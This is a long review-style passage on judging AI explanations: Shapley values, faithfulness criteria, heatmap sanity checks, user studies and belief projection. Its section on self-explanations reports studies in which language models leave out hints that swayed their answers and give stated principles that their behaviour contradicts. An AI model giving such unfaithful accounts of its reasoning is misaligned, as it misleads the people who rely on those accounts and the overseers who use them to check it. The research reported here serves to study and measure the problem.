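Now take a model that outputs 10 if features A and B are both present, and 0 otherwise. If A arrives first, it makes no difference, because A alone still gives 0. If A arrives second, it raises the output from 0 to 10. Each order has a probability of one half, so

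φ_A = ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (10 − 0) = 5,

and B also gets 5 by the same calculation. The scores add up to 10, and the two features, which play identical roles, get identical scores. In fact efficiency and symmetry by themselves force this answer.

A person who reads "A: 5, B: 5" will naturally infer that removing A would halve the output, but the output would fall to 0. The explanation satisfies every axiom but is likely to give the reader a false belief. A Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added, so it does not predict what happens when one feature is removed. Few loan applicants will read a bar chart that way.

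Another system-centred criterion does detect the problem. Infidelity compares the change that the scores predict with the change that actually occurs:

INFD = average of [ φ·*I* − ( *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*) ) ]²,

where *I* is the part of the input that the researcher takes away and φ·*I* is the change that the scores predict for it. Removing A should cost 5 according to the scores and actually costs 10, for a squared error of 25. Removing B gives the same error, and removing both gives none, because the scores correctly predict a loss of 10. The average over these three removals is about 16.7. Scores of 6⅔ each would reduce it to about 11.1, which is the best that any pair of scores can do, but they add up to 13⅓ and so break the efficiency axiom. No pair of numbers can say that the model needs both features.

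The scores also depend on what the researcher means by an absent feature. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. If the reference point sets both inputs to 0, each gets half the credit. If it sets the first to 1 and the second to 0, the second gets all the credit. Both results are correct for their reference points, so if a bar chart omits the reference point, the recipient has to guess which one was used.

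### Why the criteria disagree

Suppose the model from the last example has a third feature, C, which adds 4 on its own, while A and B together add 6, so the output with all three is 10. Suppose also that an explanation may name only one feature. A is better than C by comprehensiveness, because removing A lowers the output by 6 and removing C lowers it by 4. But C is better by sufficiency, since it gives 4 alone and A alone gives 0. The Shapley values, which are 3 for A, 3 for B and 4 for C, also favour C. Even though we know exactly how this model works, we cannot say which feature is the more faithful explanation.

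Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can give opposite answers about which of two explanations is more faithful. They think this is inevitable because faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and accuracy requires a definite claim. A highlighted word or a score may mean that the output depends on this feature, or that this feature is enough for the output. On their view, evaluators have to decide from the explanation's purpose which claim it makes, and then test that claim. This seems right, and it means that a criterion that was supposed to be independent of the recipient is not, because what an explanation claims depends partly on how people will use it.

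Shanklin and colleagues' main example is a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in refusal letters. It uses a form of Shapley value. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a letter with room for two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason in the letter. If the credit bureau had misreported how much credit the applicant was using, she would have no reason to check. Shanklin and colleagues do not conclude that the bank should rank factors by how much correcting each one alone would change the score. If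 a model applies the same single penalty for having either or both of two faults, an applicant with both would keep the penalty after fixing one, so that method would give neither fault any weight.

Researchers have responded to such difficulties mainly by inventing more measures. Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 362 sources that proposed ways to evaluate explanations without human subjects, and found more than 400 metrics. They sorted these into 41 groups, of which 18 target faithfulness directly and 3 do so in part. Few metrics have a threshold for a good score, and researchers have not agreed on how to measure faithfulness or how to combine several scores into one. Explanation methods also produce conflicting results. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the typical rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was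 below 0.5.

This leaves practitioners with little guidance. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, and 44% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Almost a quarter had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. The sample is small, but the result is unsurprising given the problems with the metrics.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

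An explanation is plausible if it seems convincing to a person, whether or not it is faithful. For the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them, a faithful heatmap would highlight the snow and look absurd. People would find a heatmap of the animal's face sensible, even though it would misdescribe the classifier.

Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a person who sees an odd heatmap cannot tell whether the model or the explanation method has gone wrong. A sensible heatmap, such as one that highlights an animal's face, is also ambiguous. The model may have used the face, or it may have used the snow and the method misrepresented this, and a person cannot tell which by studying the heatmap more closely.

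In a survey that Stefanowski describes, 148 people chose the best heatmaps explaining an image classifier's decisions about animals, without knowing which method had produced each one. ProtoPNet scored highest, with 1,045 points against 763 and 643 for the other methods. The respondents had also said which parts of each animal they thought mattered for recognising it, such as the stripes on tigers and zebras, and their choices correlated with those expectations. The survey therefore measured how well the heatmaps matched people's expectations, and gives no evidence about how the network recognised the animals.

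The same confusion can enter automatic tests. Many researchers score a heatmap by whether its brightest point falls inside a box drawn by hand around the object, or score highlighted words by their overlap with the words that human readers marked. If the model used the background, an accurate heatmap will fail such a test. In a better test, the researcher adds a meaningless word to the training texts so that it predicts the label, confirms that the trained model relies on it, and then checks whether the explanation ranks that word near the top. This compares the explanation with what the model uses, but it shows only how well the method detects a known shortcut.

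### Heatmaps that barely depended on the model

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues exposed the best-known failure of plausible explanations with two "sanity checks" for heatmaps. In the first, the researcher replaces the network's trained parameters with random numbers, usually layer by layer from the output back, and compares the new heatmap with the original at each step. This erases what the network learned, so a heatmap that explained that learning should change beyond recognition. In the second, the researcher trains a network on data with shuffled labels, so that it cannot learn what a wolf looks like, and again checks that the heatmap changes.

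Two popular methods, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed the first check. Their heatmaps, which people had admired, were outlines of the input and looked much the same after randomisation. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) explains why such maps can look convincing: an edge detector also produces a coherent picture of the object, with no connection to any decision.

These checks have since become routine, and some methods still fail them. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of a classifier for crop diseases, heatmaps from a method called SmoothGrad kept a correlation of 0.75 with the originals after the final classifying layer was randomised, and 0.81 after the next layer was randomised as well. The correlation fell to 0.32 only when earlier layers were also randomised. For another method, Grad-CAM, it fell to 0.39 after the first step. SmoothGrad had also been better than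 Grad-CAM at locating the diseased part of the leaf, but that seems less impressive given how little its heatmaps changed when the last layers were randomised. Sarpong and Commey list SmoothGrad among the methods that passed the original checks, so a method that passes on one network can fail on another.

Critics have also questioned the test itself. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) notes published shortcomings of randomising layers from the output backwards, and uses the check only as a complement to other tests. One method in that study, SplitLRP, produced almost identical heatmaps (a rank correlation of about 1.00) after the last three layers were randomised. This counts against the method, but the earlier layers were still intact, and some resemblance might be legitimate if they are mainly responsible for locating the object. Passing the test also proves less than failing it, because a heatmap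 that changes completely when the model changes could still be wrong about both models.

### Self-explanations

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that the text a language model produces when asked for its reasons is not an explanation. The model generates this text as it does any other, by predicting one word after another. It does not consult its parameters, its training data or the activations that led to the answer, so Sarkar thinks the text cannot reflect them. He calls such texts "exoplanations" because they are outside the process they are supposed to describe. His example is a New York lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether a court case it had cited was real. ChatGPT answered that the case was in the legal databases, but it was not.

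Sarkar's conclusion that a true report is impossible goes too far. The same trained parameters produce both the answer and the explanation, and a model explaining an answer it has just given can still draw on internal states from earlier in the conversation. Researchers can measure whether its explanations contain any information about its behaviour.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did so with 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. A second language model then predicted what the first would say about a similar patient who differed in at most two respects. It made this prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

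NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rose from 80% to 86%, for example, the score would be 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of questions, the models scored between 11% and 37%. Their explanations also helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues infer that the models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

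That finding counts against the strongest version of Sarkar's claim. However, it shows that models can describe their general tendencies, which is less than reporting the computation behind a particular answer. A person may know that he is strict about lateness without knowing why he snapped at someone this morning. Some explanations were also misleading. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of them led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, and explained that when the numbers are equal it follows a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

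Researchers have also tested whether the reasoning a model writes before its answer mentions what influenced that answer. They ask a multiple-choice question without and then with a hint, such as an expert's supposed opinion, and when the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 models with publicly available parameters and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Keywords acknowledging the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, which are all that many users read. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it. A simpler possibility is that the final answers are shorter and leave more out.

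These percentages depend on how the responses are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Mayne and colleagues add that such tests stop working as models improve, because they can't detect anything when a model ignores the hint. Checking whether the model acknowledges a hint is also a weak test, since the reasoning may mention the expert and leave out everything else that influenced the answer.

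A different approach measures whether each step of the reasoning made a difference. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, stopped small models partway through mathematics problems and had them finish 50 times from the same point. The share of runs that reach the original answer estimates how likely that answer is from there. The importance of a step *a*, after the text *s*, is then

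*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*),

the probability of the original answer with the step in place minus the probability just before it. In one solution to a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. This had no effect. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the probability of its final answer rose from about 52% to 94%. The two sentences look equally important on the page. Other language models, asked to pick out the important steps from the text, did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what the measurements allow.

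A model may write much of its visible reasoning after it has settled on an answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that models typically reach a stable, confident answer quite suddenly, often in a single step, and then keep writing text that doesn't change that answer's probability. Cutting the reasoning off at that point shortened it by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance. So a reader who finds a careful double-check near the end of the reasoning should not assume that the answer depended on it. The earlier steps may well have mattered, but only an intervention on the model can show which ones did.

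### What only these criteria can establish

Moshkovitz and colleagues hold that faithfulness is necessary in most cases but not sufficient. The case for requiring it is strongest when the person giving the explanation has something to hide. US rules require that the reasons in a lender's refusal letter "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin and colleagues trace this partly to the law's purpose of discouraging discrimination, since a lender free to choose its reasons could give an innocent one. Suppose a bank's model gives women lower scores, but the bank tells them they were refused because of short employment. The applicants might find this explanation clear and believable, and even plan their careers around it. A large study of them could record all of that without revealing that the reason was false. An auditor could discover this by changing only the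 sex on an application and rerunning the model.

The guided backpropagation heatmaps were a similar case. Viewers' opinions could not have revealed that the maps fit the network poorly, because the maps looked right. Even a study in which people correctly predicted the network's outputs would not have shown a good fit, since anyone who can see a wolf in a picture can guess that a good classifier will label it "wolf".

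System-centred tests are also needed to find out why a recipient has made a mistake. Suppose a person wrongly predicts that removing A will halve the output. Her error alone doesn't show whether the explanation gave false scores or she misread true ones. Checking the scores against the model shows that they are correct Shapley values, and the infidelity calculation shows that no other pair of scores would describe every removal correctly. Teaching her more about Shapley values might help a little, but it would be easier to replace the two numbers with the sentence "the output is 10 only if A and B are both present".

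## The case for judging explanations by what recipients come to believe

Replacing two correct scores with a plain sentence is an improvement only if an explanation should do something for the person who reads it. Critics of system-centred evaluation think it should. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People give explanations in order to change what someone believes.
2. Researchers mostly judge explanation methods without looking at recipients.
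3. An explanation can pass system-centred tests and still fail to produce the intended belief.
4. System-centred tests therefore cannot show by themselves that an explanation has succeeded.

The conclusion does not depend on the claim about researchers' habits. If everyone already studied recipients, the conclusion would still follow, but it would change nothing in practice. Some supporters also overstate the conclusion. It does not imply that researchers can do without system-centred tests, or that every study with people would be better than those tests.

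### What explanations are for

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, quote the psychologist Denis Hilton: "Someone explains something to someone." On this view, a heatmap that nobody looks at has not yet explained anything. An answer's usefulness also depends on what the listener wanted to know. In one of their examples, someone asks why Mr Jones opened the window and is told that he was hot. This is true, but it is useless if she wanted to know why he didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, since being hot would explain either choice, or why Ms Smith, who was sitting closer to the window, hadn't opened it. A refused loan applicant who wonders why her colleague got the loan on the same salary learns just as little from a chart that ranks income first.

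Miller and his co-authors argue that AI researchers mostly build explanations for themselves. They compare this to Alan Cooper's complaint that software is bad because programmers design it for people like themselves, which he called the inmates running the asylum. In their view, letting the experts who understand a model best decide what counts as a good explanation of it will often fail. Of the 17 papers on explainable AI they found in a 2017 workshop's reading list, only one had derived its method from social-science research on how people explain things.

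European law also treats explanations as a way to inform someone. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), finds five purposes in the legal texts. Explanations should let people contest decisions, give people some influence over systems that affect them, help providers and overseers control a system's performance, help them evaluate individual outputs, and make public administration transparent. All five depend on what someone comes to believe. For example, an applicant can hardly contest a refusal without knowing what it was based on. The report concludes that the only way to define a "meaningful" explanation is to study how explanations affect people.

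Two cases seem to be exceptions to the first premise. A duty to give reasons can restrain a bank even if no applicant opens her letter, because the bank may drop a model whose reasons would look bad. But the bank has something to fear only if an applicant or a regulator might read the letter and believe it. An explanation may also confirm what its recipient already thought, as when a heatmap highlights a tumour that the doctor had already spotted. The premise therefore seems right only if "change" includes making a belief firmer or better founded.

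### How often researchers study recipients

The best-known figure comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They spent three months with a professional librarian designing a search of Scopus, a large database of research papers. The search found 18,254 English-language papers, excluding reviews and workshop papers, with a term such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning" in the title or abstract. Of these, 253 also had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. They read those 253 and found that 128 reported an evaluation with people, 109 did not, and 16 were off topic. Since 128 is 0.7% of 18,254, they concluded that fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI offer evidence that people can understand the explanations. Suh had expected 40%, or 30% if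 pessimistic, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where she works.

The figure is almost certainly too low. The second search looked for "human" or "user" just before "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback" or "interview", but not before "study". It would therefore have missed an abstract that mentioned a "user study", the field's usual name for such research, or "200 participants", unless the abstract also used one of the other phrases. Reading a few hundred of the remaining 18,001 papers at random would have shown how many user studies the search missed, but Suh and her co-authors did not report such a check. They argue that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%.

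Smaller surveys give higher figures. Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in 11% of papers from three leading conferences. Suh and colleagues cite a review of 300 papers in which one in five had evaluated explanations with users, and another in which 8 of 25 had. The table in Miller and colleagues' survey shows that 4 of its 17 papers on explanation had done so, although Suh and colleagues mistakenly report that none had.

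The 0.7% is also a share of all papers on explainable AI, not just those that claim to help a reader. The search would have included a paper that merely applied SHAP to hospital records. Suh and her co-authors acknowledge that some scientists use explanations to make discoveries, which other experts can check directly. They suspect that such papers are a small minority, but they did not count them. The argument depends only on the claim that researchers *mostly* judge explanations without recipients, and at least two-thirds of the papers in each of these surveys did so.

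Researchers who run a user study may still learn little about what the participants believe. Many of the 128 papers relied on questions such as whether participants thought the method was explainable (yes or no). Others asked participants to compare the new explanation with an obviously worse one, for instance one with grammatical errors. Thirteen papers did not give the number of participants. Many recruited students, although prior research had questioned this practice when the intended users are doctors or pilots. Some relied on two or three experts.

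Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 papers that did contain user studies and found similar weaknesses. The participants and tasks bore little resemblance to real users and uses, and most of the studies were hard to reproduce, did not discuss their limitations, or lacked a comparison with a baseline or a placebo explanation. A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but contains no useful information. For example, the bank might tell an applicant that it refused her because the model's score for her application was too low. If this satisfies people as much as a list of weights does, the content of the list has contributed nothing to their satisfaction. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) similarly criticise the common practice of comparing a new explanation with none at all, since they expect almost any explanation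 to do better.

All 607 papers include a user study, so they cannot be used to estimate how common user studies are. But they outnumber the 128 that Suh and her co-authors found by nearly five to one. Even if the Scopus search had returned all 607, which is unlikely, they would make up only 3.3% of its results. The share of papers that test what recipients believe must be smaller than the share with user studies, though nobody seems to have measured it.

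### Accurate explanations and false beliefs

Shapley values that correctly describe a model can lead people to expect the wrong result when one feature is removed. Decision trees are a simpler example. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of questions, and people can read it from a diagram. The diagram is perfectly faithful because it is the model. Yet *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (Sokol and Vogt, 2024) cites research in which such diagrams misled people into thinking that the first question was the most important.

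Suppose the first question in a bank's decision tree is whether the applicant is already a customer. The bank then approves customers who earn at least £34,000 and other people who earn at least £35,000, so being a customer matters only to applicants who earn between those amounts. A diagram of this tree would pass any test of faithfulness, but it could still mislead a woman who earns £25,000. She may think that being a customer would help her, open an account and apply again, and the bank would refuse her again.

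Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, trace such errors to what explanations leave out. They argue that people tend to understand a machine's behaviour much as they understand each other's, in terms of how it represents the world. In their main example, a self-driving car does 50 km/h in a 20 km/h zone because dirt on its camera made it misread a sign. It then hits a bump, leaves the road and crashes into a wall. A full account covers four things:

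- how the car represented the sign (as a limit of 50);
- what caused that representation (the sign, the camera and the dirt);
- what contributed to the crash without affecting the representation (the bump);
- what would have happened otherwise (with a clean camera, the car would not have misread the sign).

If an explanation omits something relevant, recipients may fill the gap themselves and get it wrong.

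All the common kinds of explanation that Jacovi and his co-authors examine have such gaps. Suppose a classifier judges the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" to be positive, and a feature attribution highlights "Mexican" without showing whether the classifier treats the word as a nationality or as a type of food. One reader may expect a different result for "Best Indian", and another for "Best fish". Other methods search a network for concepts that people use, and might show that it classified a cat as a carnivore because it detected whiskers. A reader will probably assume that the network found them on the cat, but it may have mistaken blades of grass for whiskers. If so, she will be surprised when it classifies a tortoise in long grass as a carnivore.

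A gap can also lead people to interpret the same explanation differently in different cases. Some methods pick out the training picture that most influenced a decision. If the network correctly classifies a cat as a carnivore and the method picks out a picture of a tiger, people will look for what the two animals have in common, such as stripes. If the network wrongly classifies a lion as a non-carnivore and the method picks out the same tiger, they may look for what sets the two animals apart.

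Jacovi and his co-authors imagined these readers, so their examples cannot show how often real people draw the wrong conclusions. But the argument requires only that accurate explanations can fail, and the research on decision trees, which involved real people, supports that claim.

While researchers often start with mathematical properties that seem desirable and then look for methods that have them, Jacovi and his co-authors propose starting with what the recipient infers. They count an explanation as successful if it gives the recipient a *coherent* mental model of the system, meaning one that further observations of the system's behaviour do not contradict. Other criteria matter only if they help achieve this. Completeness, for example, means covering whatever recipients would otherwise make up. The recipient should also be able to try new cases, because a contradiction gives her a chance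 to correct her mental model. The restaurant reader could type in "Best fish" and see whether the system does what she expects. Jacovi and his co-authors leave it to society or regulators to decide how long people must search for contradictions before they call an explanation good enough.

One might object to the step from "can fail" to "cannot show", because a test can be good evidence without being a guarantee. If nine out of ten faithful heatmaps gave doctors the right belief, a faithfulness score would be a useful shortcut. But researchers could discover this only by studying doctors, and they would have to check again for patients. This is why the conclusion includes the words "by themselves". Miller and colleagues do not want experiments with people in every paper, and they regard substitute tests as valid, especially early in a method's development.

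### Developers, auditors and the right participants

Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Explain to Question not to Justify*, object that much of the field does not aim to persuade users. They distinguish two research cultures, which they call BLUE and RED. BLUE research explains decisions to customers and patients, and focuses on trust, ethics and legal rights. RED research helps developers and auditors explore models and find faults in them. They think the field neglects RED research, partly because reviewers expect new methods to come with user studies. A developer may use a complicated technique to repair a model that customers will never see explained. Testing the technique on customers would be pointless, and the demand for such tests makes the technique harder to publish.

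Developers and auditors are recipients of explanations too, so not every explanation should be tested on the general public. LIME was useful to the developer of the atheism classifier because it could change what she believed the classifier was doing. A suitable study would give some developers the explanation and others only the model's outputs, and count how many in each group found the fault. The case for judging explanations by recipients' beliefs would not apply if a program used the attributions to remove features automatically and nobody read them.

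An audit requires particular care over accuracy, because an auditor's mistaken belief that a model is fair may affect everyone it scores. Auditors can still misread an accurate explanation, though they have more time than most recipients. CERRE contrasts investigators, who review a decision afterwards under little time pressure, with employees who must check every facial recognition match and have very little time for each. The same ten-page analysis could produce a well-founded belief in the investigator but not in the employee.

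Biecek and Samek also consider it a fallacy that a user study is the ultimate validation of an explanation method, partly because the participants may be the wrong people. If an explanation is for expert radiologists, testing it on inexperienced medical students may give misleading results. They would judge a method by whether it brings a measurable benefit, which may differ for a patient, a radiologist and a developer. This is compatible with the argument's conclusion, which is about what system-centred tests cannot show and does not claim that user studies settle the matter. It does mean that researchers must decide whose belief they care about before they recruit participants. Measuring benefit is also different from measuring belief, since a heatmap might improve a radiologist's diagnoses merely by making her look at each scan for longer, whatever she believes about the model.

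Suh and colleagues reply to a broader form of the objection, that people are biased and representative samples are hard to find. They point out that researchers already accept both problems in the datasets they use to measure accuracy, which also come from people and contain their biases.

### Testing the algorithm and its presentation separately

Sokol and Vogt agree that user studies are indispensable, but object to treating an explanation as a single thing. An algorithm extracts information from the model, and an interface presents it to someone. If participants in a study misunderstand the result, the fault could be in either. LIME's algorithm alone has three parts, which choose the features to report, generate the altered copies and fit the weighted sum. Sokol and Vogt recommend testing as software engineers do, starting with each part by itself, then the parts in combination, then the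 whole system, and finally whether it meets users' needs.

On this approach, a researcher who invents a faster way to compute counterfactual explanations would not need a new user study. Sokol and Vogt think people have already tested this type of explanation thoroughly, so she would only have to show that her algorithm's statements are correct and have the technical properties users need. This would save a lot of work, because user studies are expensive and hard to repeat, whereas she could compute another metric in an afternoon.

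However, separate tests will miss faults in how the parts fit together. The scores in a bar chart can be correct and the chart easy to read, while people still misunderstand what the scores mean. Sokol and Vogt also warn that results from user studies often do not transfer to new settings, which is hard to reconcile with their claim about counterfactuals. For example, telling an applicant that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan is good guidance if the bank's model uses income alone, but not if changing jobs to earn more would count against them. Separate tests are the best way to find out why an explanation failed, but somebody still has to check whether the whole explanation works for the people who will use it. Sokol and Vogt's proposed framework includes such a check.

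### A convincing lie

If the aim of an explanation is to produce a belief, a lie that everyone believes would seem to be an excellent explanation. For example, a bank might mark women down but tell them that the reason was their short employment. The applicants may really believe this, and a test that measured only whether the explanation produced a real belief would give the bank a perfect score.

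Jacovi and colleagues say that accuracy is not part of their definition of success, and that faithfulness is useful but not necessary. They argue that no readable explanation of a complex model is likely to be completely faithful, and that people accept explanations from each other without a guarantee. But the coherence they propose offers some protection against false beliefs, which tend to lead to contradictions. If an applicant could see the bank's other decisions, she might find a man with the same income who got the loan after only three months in his job.

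In practice she sees only one decision, and even the full record might not correct her false belief. If every recent applicant with a short time in work happened to be a woman, nothing in the record would contradict the bank's explanation. Only a test on the model itself, like the auditor's, would show that the belief is false. Someone with access to the system therefore has to check whether a recipient's belief is true, because a false belief can fit everything the recipient has seen.

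Recipients also can't be relied on to reject false explanations. According to the research that Miller and his co-authors review, people don't judge an explanation mainly by whether the stated cause is probably true. They also care whether it is useful, relevant and consistent with what they already know, and they favour simple explanations more than the evidence warrants. Experiments with misleading explanations have confirmed that people sometimes accept them.

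The first premise therefore needs another correction. A bank that wants to hide discrimination succeeds on its own terms when its customers believe the lie. But the applicant wants to know whether she has grounds for a complaint and what she could do differently, and a false belief helps with neither. If success means success for the recipient, she must form the belief and the belief must be true. Sokol and Vogt reach a similar view, arguing that an effective but incorrect explanation can be dangerous and that a correct but ineffective one is a waste of effort.

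Sokol and Vogt apply the test of correctness to the information that the algorithm extracts. It is better to apply it to the belief that the recipient forms, because the two can come apart:

| Explanation | Is it accurate? | Belief the recipient forms | Is the belief true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "An income of £45,000 would have secured the loan" | Yes | The bank would have approved her at £45,000 | Yes |
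| Decision tree that starts with customer status | Yes | Customer status matters most | No |
| Subway map with distorted distances | No | Where to change trains | Yes |
| "You had not been in your job long enough", from a bank that marks women down | No | Her sex played no part | No |

Researchers can often test both parts at once by asking the recipient what the model would do in a new case and then running the model on that case. If an applicant expects approval after another year in her job, for example, they can change that detail and see whether the model approves her. Beliefs about the model's reasons are harder to test, because she may predict its decisions correctly for a wrong reason. Researchers need cases in which the stated reason and the suspected one would lead to different decisions, such as two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex.

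The bank can still meet this standard while leaving out the factor that counted most. Suppose an applicant lost 5 points for short employment and 20 for being a woman. A letter that mentions only employment is accurate, and she may form the true belief that employment counted against her. To prevent this, someone other than the bank must decide in advance what she should come to believe, such as which factor counted most. The law specifies this only loosely. CERRE notes that European texts variously require "main parameters", "reasons" and "meaningful information about the logic involved", and recommends guidelines to harmonise them.

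### Giving up on explanations for users

Afroogh and colleagues also want explanations to be both true and understandable, but they conclude that after-the-fact explanations of opaque models cannot be both. A faithful description would overwhelm most people with detail, and simplifying it enough for them to follow would misrepresent the model. They would therefore stop offering such explanations to users and have experts in the relevant field verify the system's outputs instead. Developers could still use tools such as LIME and SHAP to study models, as long as they do not present the results as reasons for real-world decisions.

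Afroogh and his co-authors compare AI systems to acetaminophen (paracetamol). Nobody fully understands how the drug works, but patients have taken it safely for decades because clinical testing has shown that it does work. They want trials of AI systems too, and think good ones would make explanations for users unnecessary. Suh and her co-authors also appeal to drug trials, but they want the explanations themselves to be tested. They argue that no company would sell a drug it had not tested on patients, so nobody should release an explanation without testing it on the people it is for.

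Afroogh and his co-authors support their conclusion with what they call a paradox. Many explanation methods describe an opaque model with the help of a second, simpler one. If the second model matches the first completely, they argue, the first was never opaque and needed no explanation. If the match is incomplete, a third model must explain how the two are related, and so on without end. But an incomplete match does not require a third model. The bank can check its statement about an income of £45,000 without one. We also don't have to choose between faithful and simple explanations, because a partial account can be both true and easy to follow, which was also the objection to Páez. Afroogh and his co-authors obscure this possibility in their glossary by defining such explanations as either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness.

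They are more persuasive when they reject the compromise of having experts check explanations. If an explanation misrepresents the model, an expert's approval only makes the misinformation more credible. This is a good reason to test explanations against the system before anyone endorses them, and it supports requiring the belief to be true.

Expert verification is probably better than any explanation for someone who only wants to know whether to rely on a system, as Ferrario and Loi argued about test results, but it does much less for someone who wants to challenge a decision. An applicant refused by the bank cannot tell from a certificate that its model is right 95% of the time whether her case is one of the other 5%. If a letter stated that the model had used an income of £3,000, she could see that a clerk had left out a zero. Afroogh and his co-authors describe letting people contest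 incorrect decisions as one aim of explanation, and concede that expert panels can be biased, slow and open to capture by powerful interests. Their advice to give up makes sense for systems about which every short explanation leaves people with false beliefs, but researchers can identify those systems only by testing explanations on the people who would receive them.

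## How a recipient's existing beliefs shape what an explanation conveys

An explanation that works for one group may not work for another, because people interpret it in light of what they already believe. Suppose the bank tells two refused applicants that short employment counted most against them. One already believed that banks care about steady work, so the letter confirms her belief. The other believed that only income matters, so she must give up either that belief or the bank's account. If researchers knew how people combine explanations with their existing beliefs, they could predict such differences without running a new study each time.

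### Belief projection

People who know little about an AI system tend to assume that it would judge as they do. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) calls this belief projection. The idea comes from research on how people predict each other. When they know nothing about a stranger's preferences, they start from their own.

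Yang, Vong and their co-authors told online participants that a robot had learned to classify images but sometimes made mistakes. In each of 150 trials, participants saw a picture and two labels, such as "barn" and "flagpole", and guessed which label the robot had chosen. The "robot" was the neural network ResNet-50, and it had mislabelled 100 of the 150 pictures. Someone who recognised every picture and expected the robot to choose the same labels she would could predict all of its successes and none of its errors. The 76 participants who received no explanation tended towards this pattern. They predicted 85.3% of the successes but only 32.5% of the errors, and were right 49.8% of the time overall, which is no better than guessing.

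These figures could also mean that people simply expect AI to be accurate. As further evidence, the researchers report that participants correctly predicted more of the AI's successes and fewer of its errors when the categories were familiar. But participants who trusted the AI to be right would show the same pattern, because they could pick the right label only if they knew it. The researchers did not ask participants for their own labels and assumed that these mostly matched the correct ones.

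Researchers can distinguish the two possibilities by asking questions that have no correct answer. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) had 300 people in the United States make nine economic choices, such as how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger. The participants then predicted what GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, had chosen on average when acting for a human user, and earned a bonus for each prediction that came within 10%. On every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants who gave more also expected GPT-4o to give more.

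He and his co-authors describe a person's prediction as

ρ × (her own choice) + (1 − ρ) × (the average human choice) + *r* × *b*,

where *b* is the difference between the AI's choice and the average human one, ρ is how far she projects her own preferences, and *r* is how much of the difference she anticipates. Suppose people give 30 tokens on average, the AI gives 50, and she would give 10. If ρ is 0.5 and *r* is 0.2, she predicts 5 + 15 + 4 = 24 tokens. She would get the right answer, 50, if ρ were 0 and *r* were 1.

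Projection of this kind can be reasonable, because a person's own choice is some evidence of what other people would choose, and language models learn from what people write. When 300 new participants predicted other people's choices instead of the AI's, they projected about as strongly, but their predictions were much more accurate. He and colleagues found that people who had used such AI systems more neither projected noticeably less nor predicted the AI's choices better. The experiment included no explanations, so it cannot show whether an explanation would have corrected the participants' predictions.

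However, people do not simply assume that an AI system is like them. In experiments reported in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants overestimated how well AI agents would perform relative to themselves. They also expected an agent that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

### Reading a heatmap against one's own

People who expect a system to judge as they do may also expect it to have the same reasons. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) uses this assumption in a mathematical model of how people read heatmaps. In the model, a recipient compares the heatmap she sees with the one she would have drawn to justify each possible label. The closer the match for a given label, the more the heatmap counts as evidence for that label.

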